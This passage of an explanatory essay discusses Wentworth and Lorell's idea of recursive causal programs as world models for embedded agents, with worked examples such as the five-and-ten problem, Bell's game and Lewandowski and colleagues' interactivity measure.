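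They expect that most updates won't have to travel far. For example, Wentworth learns nothing about the price of gasoline from a bird flying past his office. The noisy queue supports this, since a message loses a fifth of its strength at every step. But a message loses no strength in a chain of exact copies, and the world contains many nearly exact copies, such as computer files and DNA.

Another difficulty is that a simple algorithm may count evidence twice when the evidence can reach a variable by two routes. Counting Cheryl's banana twice would raise the probability of a deficiency to 0.95. Diagrams in which calls share nodes, such as the small one for the Fibonacci numbers, contain many such routes. Wentworth and Lorell describe the exact form of a message-passing algorithm for big, complex models as an open problem. Pfeffer and colleagues implemented a version of their truncation method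 with message passing, but their guarantee about the bounds doesn't cover it, because message passing is only approximate in general.

For decisions, Wentworth and Lorell propose calculating only the difference in expected utility between the options. Someone who is choosing between lamb karahi and a burrito for lunch doesn't need to work out how much a father's collection of old milk bottles is worth, because lunch won't affect it. If utility is a sum of parts u_1 + u_2 + ..., then

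E[U | karahi] − E[U | burrito] = Σ (E[u_i | karahi] − E[u_i | burrito]),

and every part that lunch doesn't affect contributes 0. The computer can therefore follow the consequences of the choice outward through the diagram and stop where the differences vanish. The milk bottles drop out because utility is a sum here. If the parts multiplied each other, the value of the bottles would still scale the difference, although it might not change which lunch is better.

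Stopping early also requires the distant effects to be small in total. If a choice affects a single chain, and the effect shrinks by a factor of 0.8 at every step, then everything from step 20 on makes up about 1 percent of the total. But if every variable affects two others by the same factor, the combined effect at each step is 1.6 times that of the step before. Ignoring the distant effects is then safe only if most of them cancel out or concern things that matter little. Wentworth and Lorell expect differences to fall off quickly in practice but don't prove it.

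They also suggest that an agent could store the values of intermediate goals, such as having money, instead of deriving them from its final goals every time. Like the stored factorials, these values can become inconsistent. A local check can detect this. For example, if f(3) is 11 and f(4) is still 24, then f(4) is not 4 × f(3). For stored goals, the corresponding check is the Bellman equation, which in its simplest form sets the value of a situation equal to its immediate reward plus the value of the next situation. However, one repair can make another necessary, because correcting f(4) to 44 makes the stored f(5) wrong as well.

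### Trace

Wentworth's Trace library provides a representation such algorithms could use. He built it for research on causal abstraction, which aims to replace a detailed computation with a simpler one that answers the same causal questions. An abstraction algorithm takes one computation and returns another, so it needs a finite description of the whole diagram, including the parts that a particular run never reaches.

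*Trace* also requires that a user be able to change any internal variable after the fact, without declaring it beforehand. Function calls and interventions use the same mechanism, as in the factorial model.

This lets users explore and modify a recursive diagram, but not yet calculate probabilities on it efficiently. Wentworth had belief propagation, a form of message passing, in mind as a test case, along with inference more generally. He said he wasn't trying to build most of the uses he listed. When he wrote the post, the library was not yet stable, and he was still deciding whether its notation should favour interventions on the program or on the diagram of a run.

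### Learning the program from data

All these methods start from a program that someone has already written. Wentworth also wanted to learn such programs from data, which is much harder.

Witty and colleagues show how this can work on a small scale. In their example about students, one program writes other programs. It draws five numbers, such as the average skill and the strength of each effect, and flips a fair coin to decide whether belief affects success. It then writes the corresponding four-line program, edits it for each experiment, and runs it. A sampler keeps many candidate programs and gives more weight to those that fit the data. It only chooses between two diagrams, neither of which contains recursion, and estimates a few numbers. Witty and colleagues expect to need more powerful techniques for complex models and large datasets.

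With recursion, there are many more candidates. The factorial program fits the values 1, 1, 2, 6 and 24, but so does a table with five entries, and only the program gives a value for f(5). Wentworth's preference for short descriptions would favour the program once the table became long enough. However, the number of possible programs grows exponentially with length, and some never stop. No algorithm can always detect in advance which ones these are.

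The data may also fail to distinguish the candidates. The learner needs experiments to choose between the two programs that fit Cheryl's mornings, and records of unfinished runs to choose between recursion probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6.

Some methods, such as the PC algorithm, search for causal arrows without assuming a particular form for the equations. OmegaC and other probabilistic languages can't reason about models whose equations are unknown. But the PC algorithm starts from a fixed list of variables, whereas someone learning a recursive program has to discover which variables exist.

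## Why embedded-agency researchers use recursive programs as world models

Most theories of rational choice describe an agent that acts on its world from outside. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate this in *Embedded Agency* with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He affects the game only through the controller and sees it only on the screen, and his mind can hold the entire game, along with every other game he might be playing. Their second character, Emmy, is part of the world she is trying to change, so she is smaller than it and can't hold an accurate, detailed model of it in her mind.

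Agents in Emmy's position are embedded agents, and the usual theory of learning doesn't fit them. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a list of possible worlds and lowers the probability of those that fit the observations badly. Emmy can't store a complete description of even one of those worlds. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, learns well in theory because it considers every computable environment, but no computer could run it.

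Wentworth and Lorell's answer is that a short program can describe a large world.

### Storing a thousand days of weather

Suppose an agent wants to represent whether it rains on each of 1,000 days. Rain is more likely after a wet day (probability 0.6) than after a dry one (0.2), and on the first day its probability is 0.3. In Wentworth's notation, with flip(p) returning 1 with probability p, the model is

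```
day = Model {
    n         = 1000
    yesterday = do(day, n=n-1).rain
    chance    = (n == 1) ? 0.3 : (yesterday ? 0.6 : 0.2)
    rain      = flip(chance)
}
```

The agent could instead store a table with the probability of every possible sequence of wet and dry days, or a causal diagram with a separate probability table for each day. The number of probabilities it has to store is:

| Representation | 1,000 days | 2,000 days |
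|---|---|---|
| Table of all sequences | 2^1000 − 1, about 10^301 | 2^2000 − 1, about 10^602 |
| Causal diagram | 1,999 | 3,999 |
| Program | 3, plus the length | 3, plus the length |

The table needs one number fewer than there are sequences because the probabilities add up to 1. The diagram needs one number for the first day and two for each later day. In general, a binary variable with k binary direct causes needs 2^k numbers, so a diagram is compact only if each variable has few direct causes. *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* points out that even a compact diagram of the whole world would be too big for an agent inside that world. A program can be smaller still because it reuses its parts.

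The program saves space only because every day follows the same rule. If 50 of the days had their own rules, the program would also need 50 day numbers and 100 more probabilities. If all the days had unrelated rules, it would be no shorter than the diagram. Most conceivable worlds are like this last case. For example, fewer than one in 500 strings of 1,000 bits can be described in 990 bits or fewer, because there are too few descriptions that short. Wentworth and Lorell claim savings only for worlds with a lot of compressible structure.

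The program also describes the probabilities of the weather, not the actual weather. Recording which of the 1,000 days were wet takes about 800 bits on average, even with the best possible code. Similarly, a short law of physics doesn't give a short description of where everything is. Wentworth acknowledged in *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (2019) that a perfect compressed description probably doesn't exist for most real systems, such as all the atoms in the streets of New York.

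An embedded agent therefore has to discard information as well as reuse it. Wentworth calls this abstraction, which means ignoring details while still being able to make some reliable predictions. For example, a physicist predicts the pressure of a gas from a few summary numbers, without following each particle.

Wentworth and Lorell expect an agent to organise its model around latent variables, which it never observes directly but which explain why observable things go together. For example, bark, leaves, wood and roots tend to occur together, and people explain this by saying the object is a tree. Suppose an object has 20 such traits, each present or absent. A table of all combinations needs 1,048,575 probabilities. If the traits are independent once we know whether the object is a tree, we need only 41 probabilities, one for being a tree and two for each trait. A program can then reuse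 these 41 numbers for every object in a forest.

### Short programs with expensive answers

An agent can store a description that it lacks the computing power to use. In Conway's Game of Life, every cell of an infinite grid is on or off. A cell is on at the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on now, or if it is on now and exactly two neighbours are. The rule fits in a sentence, but the state of one cell after 100 steps depends on a square of 201 × 201 = 40,401 starting cells. Computing that state takes about 1.3 million applications of the rule if the computer stores every intermediate result. Without stored results, the recursion would make more than 10^95 calls.

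Some patterns in the Game of Life can be predicted without simulating every step. For example, a block of four cells never changes. No such shortcut works for every pattern, because the grid can simulate any computer program, including programs whose behaviour no algorithm can predict.

Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded World-Models* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, online version) describes an agent that knows the true physics and the starting conditions but can work out the consequences only roughly. The agent can store the right hypothesis in less space than the world takes up. Its remaining uncertainty is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what its own beliefs imply. Bayes' rule doesn't cover this, because it requires the probability of each observation under each hypothesis. An agent that can't calculate this probability doesn't know how much credit to give the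 hypothesis.

Wentworth and Lorell reply that lazy evaluation and local updates can usually avoid evaluating or changing most of the model. This is plausible for lunch orders and traffic, but less so for questions such as whether a long proof contains an error, where every step may matter.

### Five dollars or ten

An agent can have trouble evaluating its options even in a world small enough to store. Suppose an agent that wants as much money as possible can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own source code, so it may be able to work out what it will do. If it is certain that it will take the $5, it can't calculate the expected payoff of taking the $10 by conditioning on that action, because that means dividing by a probability of zero.

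Reasoning with proofs can go wrong in a stranger way. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y", where x is greater than y. The agent takes the $5 if it finds such a proof and the $10 otherwise. Let S be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0".

1. Suppose S is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof and takes the $5.
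2. The first half of S is then true, because the agent gets $5. The second half is also true, because logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false.
3. So if S is provable, S is true, and the agent's proof system can prove this too.
4. Löb's theorem says that a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S.

The agent therefore finds a proof of S if it searches long enough, and it takes the $5. We want to say that it would have received $10 if it had chosen differently, but its choice follows logically from its code, so choosing differently was impossible. A theory of logical counterfactuals would explain how to reason about such impossible alternatives, but nobody has a satisfactory one.

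Wentworth argued in 2019 that causal diagrams of programs avoid the need for such a theory. The factorial of 3 can't be 11 in mathematics, but in the diagram we could set f(3) to 11 and get 220 for f(5). We can treat the agent's choice in the same way:

```
game = Model {
    if_five = do(game, choice=5).payoff
    if_ten  = do(game, choice=10).payoff
    choice  = (if_ten > if_five) ? 10 : 5
    payoff  = choice
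}
```

The two changed copies return 5 and 10, so the agent takes the $10. Neither copy evaluates the original rule for choice, so the recursion stops after one level. This works whether or not the agent can predict its own decision, because an intervention doesn't use the probability of the action.

This example is easy because somebody has already marked one variable as the agent's choice. Demski and Garrabrant say that most of the work is dividing the world into an agent and a hole where the agent fits. An agent inside the world doesn't observe that its payoff is a function of its choice. Wentworth agrees that an agent must recognise its own computations in its model, and lists this as something a theory still has to explain.

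The answers also depend on which program computes the factorial. If a calculator looks up factorials in a table, setting its entry for f(3) to 11 leaves f(5) at 120. This is correct for that calculator, but it means the diagram models a particular computation rather than the factorial function in general.

Copies of the agent create another difficulty. Suppose two identical programs each choose whether to cooperate. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. If the agent intervenes on its own call alone, defecting is better whatever the other program does. If it intervenes on both calls at once, cooperating gives 3 points and defecting gives 1. The notation can express both interventions but doesn't determine which one the agent should use. Wentworth regards this as a question for decision theory that can wait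 until there is a theory of abstraction.

Another proposal is that the agent learn the effects of its actions by occasionally acting at random. Demski and Garrabrant object that an unpredictable action can have different effects from a habitual one. For example, an interviewer who is good at judging character would never hire a habitual thief as a security guard, but might hire an applicant who will steal once at random, because the interviewer couldn't foresee that theft.

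### What a world model has to do

An animal looking for food has to compare what would happen if it kept going straight with what would happen if it turned. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to handle a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. This result supports the view that capable agents need world models, but those models don't have to be recursive programs. A large neural network could contain the same predictions in a form that nobody can read.

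Wentworth's case for recursive causal diagrams in particular depends on four things that he thinks a theory of embedded agents must be able to represent or do:

- represent the physics of the underlying world,
- represent the chain of cause and effect by which the world produces a map of itself,
- answer counterfactual questions on the map, for example in order to plan,
- represent computations general enough for agents to carry out.

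Here, a "map" is a model and the "territory" is what it models. A recursive causal diagram can describe both, so we can compare them without translating between two kinds of mathematics. The list supports such diagrams as a reasonable choice, but doesn't show that they are the only one.

In a circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers, for example, the territory is a network of wires with voltages, and the map is the equation sum = a + b. To check the map, we set a to 5 in the equation and compute the sum. Then we set the 32 input wires for a to voltages that represent 5, run the circuit, and read its output as a number. The map is right about this intervention if the two sums agree. Many physical settings correspond to the same intervention on the map, because 0.01 volts and 0.02 volts both count as a 0. Some physical interventions have no counterpart on the map, such as fixing the voltage on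 the wire that carries a 1 from the third digit to the fourth.

*Embedded Agency via Abstraction* describes the general research problem as working out which questions can be answered reliably from a given map, which maps are small enough to be useful, and how to combine several maps. For example, a construction crew may need both a street map and a map of the water mains to decide where to dig. Writing a world model as a recursive program does not by itself solve any of these problems.

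Describing a system's internals as a causal diagram also lets a learner use more evidence. Someone trying to identify a program on a web server could collect the server's responses and search for a short program that reproduces them. They could also open the server and measure the voltages in its circuits, which might rule out many programs that give the same responses.

The latent variables of a world model need not match anything real. Wentworth and Lorell imagine an agent whose world model is the Game of Life and whose goals concern patterns on the grid. They then imagine its inputs connected to a light sensor in an office and its outputs to a motor. The agent is still a valid Bayesian agent, although its predictions are mostly wrong.

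Two accurate agents can make the same predictions but have different latent variables. One could explain a series of die rolls by an unknown bias, while the other stores only the correlations between the rolls. If someone asks what would happen after adding a weight to the die, only the first agent has a variable to intervene on.

The choice of latent variables also matters for goals. People usually want their spouse to be happy, not just to look happy, and happiness is a latent variable in their model. If happiness corresponds to nothing in the world, it is unclear what achieving the goal would mean.

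### Is physics a causal diagram?

Wentworth's other main reason for the representation is that the universe appears to be one huge causal diagram with a repeated structure. The same laws apply everywhere, and what happens at one place depends on what happened nearby a moment earlier. Every program runs on physical hardware, so its causal diagram should be a simplified version of part of the universe's.

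A commenter on his 2019 post objected that quantum physics doesn't fit this picture at microscopic precision. The objection relies on Bell's inequality, which limits the correlations that an ordinary causal diagram can produce between distant events. In a game that illustrates the limit, two players in separate rooms each receive a random question, 0 or 1, and each answers 0 or 1. They win if their answers differ when both questions are 1 and match in all other cases. They may agree on a plan beforehand but can't communicate during the game.

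If both always answer 0, they win in three of the four cases. No plan wins in all four, because to win the first three, each player would have to give the same answer to both questions, and their answers would then match in the fourth case too, which loses. Choosing between plans at random doesn't help, so in any causal diagram where the players share a past but have no arrows between their rooms, they win at most 75 percent of the time. Players who share suitable quantum particles can win about 85 percent of the time.

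Wentworth replied that quantum fields follow causality, and that a classical causal model remains possible if its state contains the entire wavefunction, the mathematical object that describes all the particles together. The model's rule is then an equation for how the wavefunction changes over time. The commenter answered that such a model is just a chain of states, one per moment, which no longer describes a world made of parts and leaves out the observations people make. Wentworth said that the wavefunction has plenty of internal structure, although its parts don't correspond neatly to places in space, and that a theory of abstraction should relate low-level parts to familiar objects.

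This reply keeps the causal diagram but requires far more storage. The wavefunction of 1,000 particles with two states each has 2^1000 components in general, about as many numbers as the table of all weather sequences. A short program can still state the rule, but the diagram loses the compactness that ordinary diagrams get from splitting the world into parts with few direct causes. The commenter granted that useful approximate descriptions look like causal diagrams, and an agent that reasons about trees and traffic needs only those. The objection therefore weakens the claim about fundamental physics much more than the case for using recursive programs as world models.

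Another commenter doubted that causation is part of the world itself. He compared two circuits. In the first, a power supply holds a 1,000-ohm resistor at 1 volt, and an engineer would say that the voltage causes a current of 1 milliamp. In the second, a supply pushes 1 milliamp through the same resistor, and an engineer would say that the current causes a voltage of 1 volt. The resistor behaves identically in both, so he concluded that the direction of causation comes from how people think.

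Wentworth answered that the two circuits respond differently to interventions. If we replace the resistor with a 2,000-ohm one, the first circuit stays at 1 volt and its current falls to half a milliamp, while the second stays at 1 milliamp and its voltage rises to 2 volts. Anyone can check this, so it is a fact about the territory, if the territory includes the supply. He conceded that the choice of counterfactuals to model belongs mainly to the map. He thought this choice wasn't arbitrary, because some groups of questions take far less information to answer than others, but he was not fully confident in this account.

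A third commenter pointed out that a supply holds its output steady by constantly measuring and correcting it. The supply therefore contains a causal loop, so even the two simple arrows are abstractions.

### When the true world is missing

Theorems about Bayesian learning often assume realizability, which means the agent gives some probability to the true world from the start. An embedded agent that leaves out details of the world may have no true hypothesis.

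One guarantee still holds even if every hypothesis is false. Predictions are scored by their loss in bits, which is higher when they gave lower probability to what was observed. If a hypothesis starts with probability 1/8, the agent's total loss is at most 3 bits more than that hypothesis's, because log₂ 8 = 3. The guarantee compares the agent only with the hypotheses it has.

Other guarantees fail, including the guarantee that the agent's beliefs will settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 60 percent of the time or that it does so 40 percent of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Starting from even odds, the agent will favour the first hypothesis by about 58 to 1 when heads are ten ahead, and the second by the same odds when tails are ten ahead. If the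 tosses continue forever, heads and tails will each repeatedly take leads of any size, so the agent will repeatedly become almost certain of one false hypothesis and then of the other.

MIRI lists other possible failures. An agent may badly misestimate averages and latent variables. It may also fail to identify causal structure, which is the most relevant here because it affects which arrows the agent would learn.

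Writing hypotheses as programs reduces the problem, because more of them fit in memory, but doesn't solve it, because a program about trees and cars is still false as a complete description of the atoms. Wentworth's approach is to accept models that answer only some questions correctly, as a street map can give the right distances even if it is wrong about potholes. A theory of abstraction should let us identify which of a model's answers to trust. It would have to provide guarantees to replace those that rely on realizability, the assumption that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses.

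### A model that contains its owner

An agent's model of the world should include the agent, and the agent includes the model. *Embedded World-Models* concludes that an agent "can't fit inside its own head," because a model that contained a full copy of itself along with anything else would have to be larger than itself.

Wentworth proposes storing a reference to the model instead of a copy. The third line of the factorial model already does this with the name "factorial", and the model of the five-and-ten problem refers to itself twice. Some programs, called quines, even produce their own full text. The model's description is finite, but the agent is too small to unroll it completely, so the agent must use lazy evaluation. Writing the description is the easy part, whether in a 2020s-style programming language or on paper. Wentworth says the interesting question is which queries the agent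 can then answer, and how fast.

Some queries never finish, such as an agent's attempt to predict its own prediction by simulating itself. Wentworth suspects that an agent could answer many questions about optimal choices efficiently in such a model, but he doesn't know how to set up those questions so that the algorithm is correct and always stops.

A reader suggested that the agent could treat itself as a black box and leave its own workings out of the model. Wentworth replied that the agent then couldn't learn from evidence about those workings. For example, a person who sees a scan of their own brain should be able to learn from it.

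Storing a world model more efficiently doesn't help when the world reacts to the model's predictions. *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* gives the example of a troll at the transport department who checks an online traffic map and closes roads to make it wrong. Suppose the map predicts 1 for a clear road and 0 for a closed one, and the troll always sets the road to the opposite. A correct prediction x would then have to satisfy x = 1 − x. Neither 0 nor 1 does, so the map can't be correct, whatever its size or format.

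Wentworth suggests that the map should randomise. Suppose 1,000 drivers follow a map's advice on two equally good routes. If the map recommends the first route to everyone, that route fills up and the recommendation is wrong. If it recommends either route with equal probability to each driver, about 500 take each one, and the prediction that both are equally fast is correct. Reflective oracles, a mathematical construction by Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano, use randomness in a similar way to let agents reason about each other without contradiction. However, MIRI notes that the agents in these models need unlimited computing power.

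A commenter on Wentworth's proposal questioned whether this randomness is the same as ordinary uncertainty. A driver who doesn't know whether a road is clear can usually go and look, but if the road's state depends on the driver's own prediction, there is no independent state to discover. The commenter also warned that choosing a map only for accuracy might favour harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. Wentworth expected the right theory to look like probability, but said that no interpretation yet covered both kinds of randomness.

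### Agents simulated inside a grid

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, give a mathematical model of an agent inside its world. Their environment has infinitely many cells and must be able to simulate any computer program. Every cell must also follow the same rule, which uses only a finite set of neighbouring cells. Their example is the Game of Life. Unrolled over time, such an environment is a causal diagram with one small piece repeated everywhere, much like Wentworth's picture of physics.

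The agent is a machine that occupies finitely many of these cells. Some cells hold its input, some its output, and the rest its internal state. If its next internal state depends only on its current internal state and input, the agent is equivalent to one that interacts with a partially observable environment, the standard model of an agent that sees only part of its surroundings. The usual division into agent and environment can therefore arise inside a single uniform world.

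Such an agent always has limits. A machine with ten two-valued internal cells has 1,024 states, so if its input stays constant, its output must eventually repeat with a period of at most 1,024. The environment may also need many steps to simulate one step of the agent, so the agent can't generally observe or process events as fast as they happen.

Lewandowski and colleagues then propose a measure of how well an agent keeps adapting, which they call interactivity:

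interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past).

Here K is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future inputs and outputs, either from scratch or given its past inputs and outputs. Constant and random behaviour both score close to zero, the first because both terms are small, and the second because both are large and knowing the past doesn't make the program much shorter. A high score requires behaviour that is complicated but predictable from experience.

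Their first theorem places the highest interactivity an agent can reach between a fixed fraction of its capacity and its full capacity, apart from constants. For the lower bound, they describe an agent that uses part of its memory to store its history and the rest to search through possible futures. For the upper bound, they assume that the agent generates its own behaviour, but they define behaviour to include inputs from the environment. For example, an agent with one bit of memory could be reading a tape that repeats the same million random bits. Its past would make its future highly predictable, and its interactivity would far exceed its capacity. The bound is more convincing for an agent that observes only its own actions.

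Under the second theorem, an agent maximising a practical version of interactivity is limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning. The practical version compares the errors of a frozen predictor with those of a predictor that keeps learning. If the learning predictor also stops learning, the two are identical and the score is zero. This part of the theorem follows almost directly from the chosen goal and doesn't show that agents with other goals must keep learning.

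In the experiments, the agent observes only its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers. One component predicts future actions, and another chooses actions that a learning predictor can follow but a frozen one can't. When the component choosing actions was a deep linear network, the agent sustained its interactivity and produced slowly changing waves. When it was a network with ReLU, a common nonlinear function, the interactivity score collapsed and the actions had no predictable structure. Adding layers to the linear network raised its score considerably, while widening them helped only a little. The networks had at most four layers, and Lewandowski and colleagues say that unstable training could partly explain the difference.

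The work supports the premise that an agent inside a computational world is limited by its position there, but it doesn't test recursive programs as world models. The predictor in the experiments is a single matrix of a million weights, with no reusable submodels and no interventions. It works within its limits by continually replacing what it has learned, while Wentworth and Lorell's agent would try to store a compact description that stays useful. An embedded agent could do both, for instance by keeping a lasting model of how weather works and updating only its estimate of today's weather.
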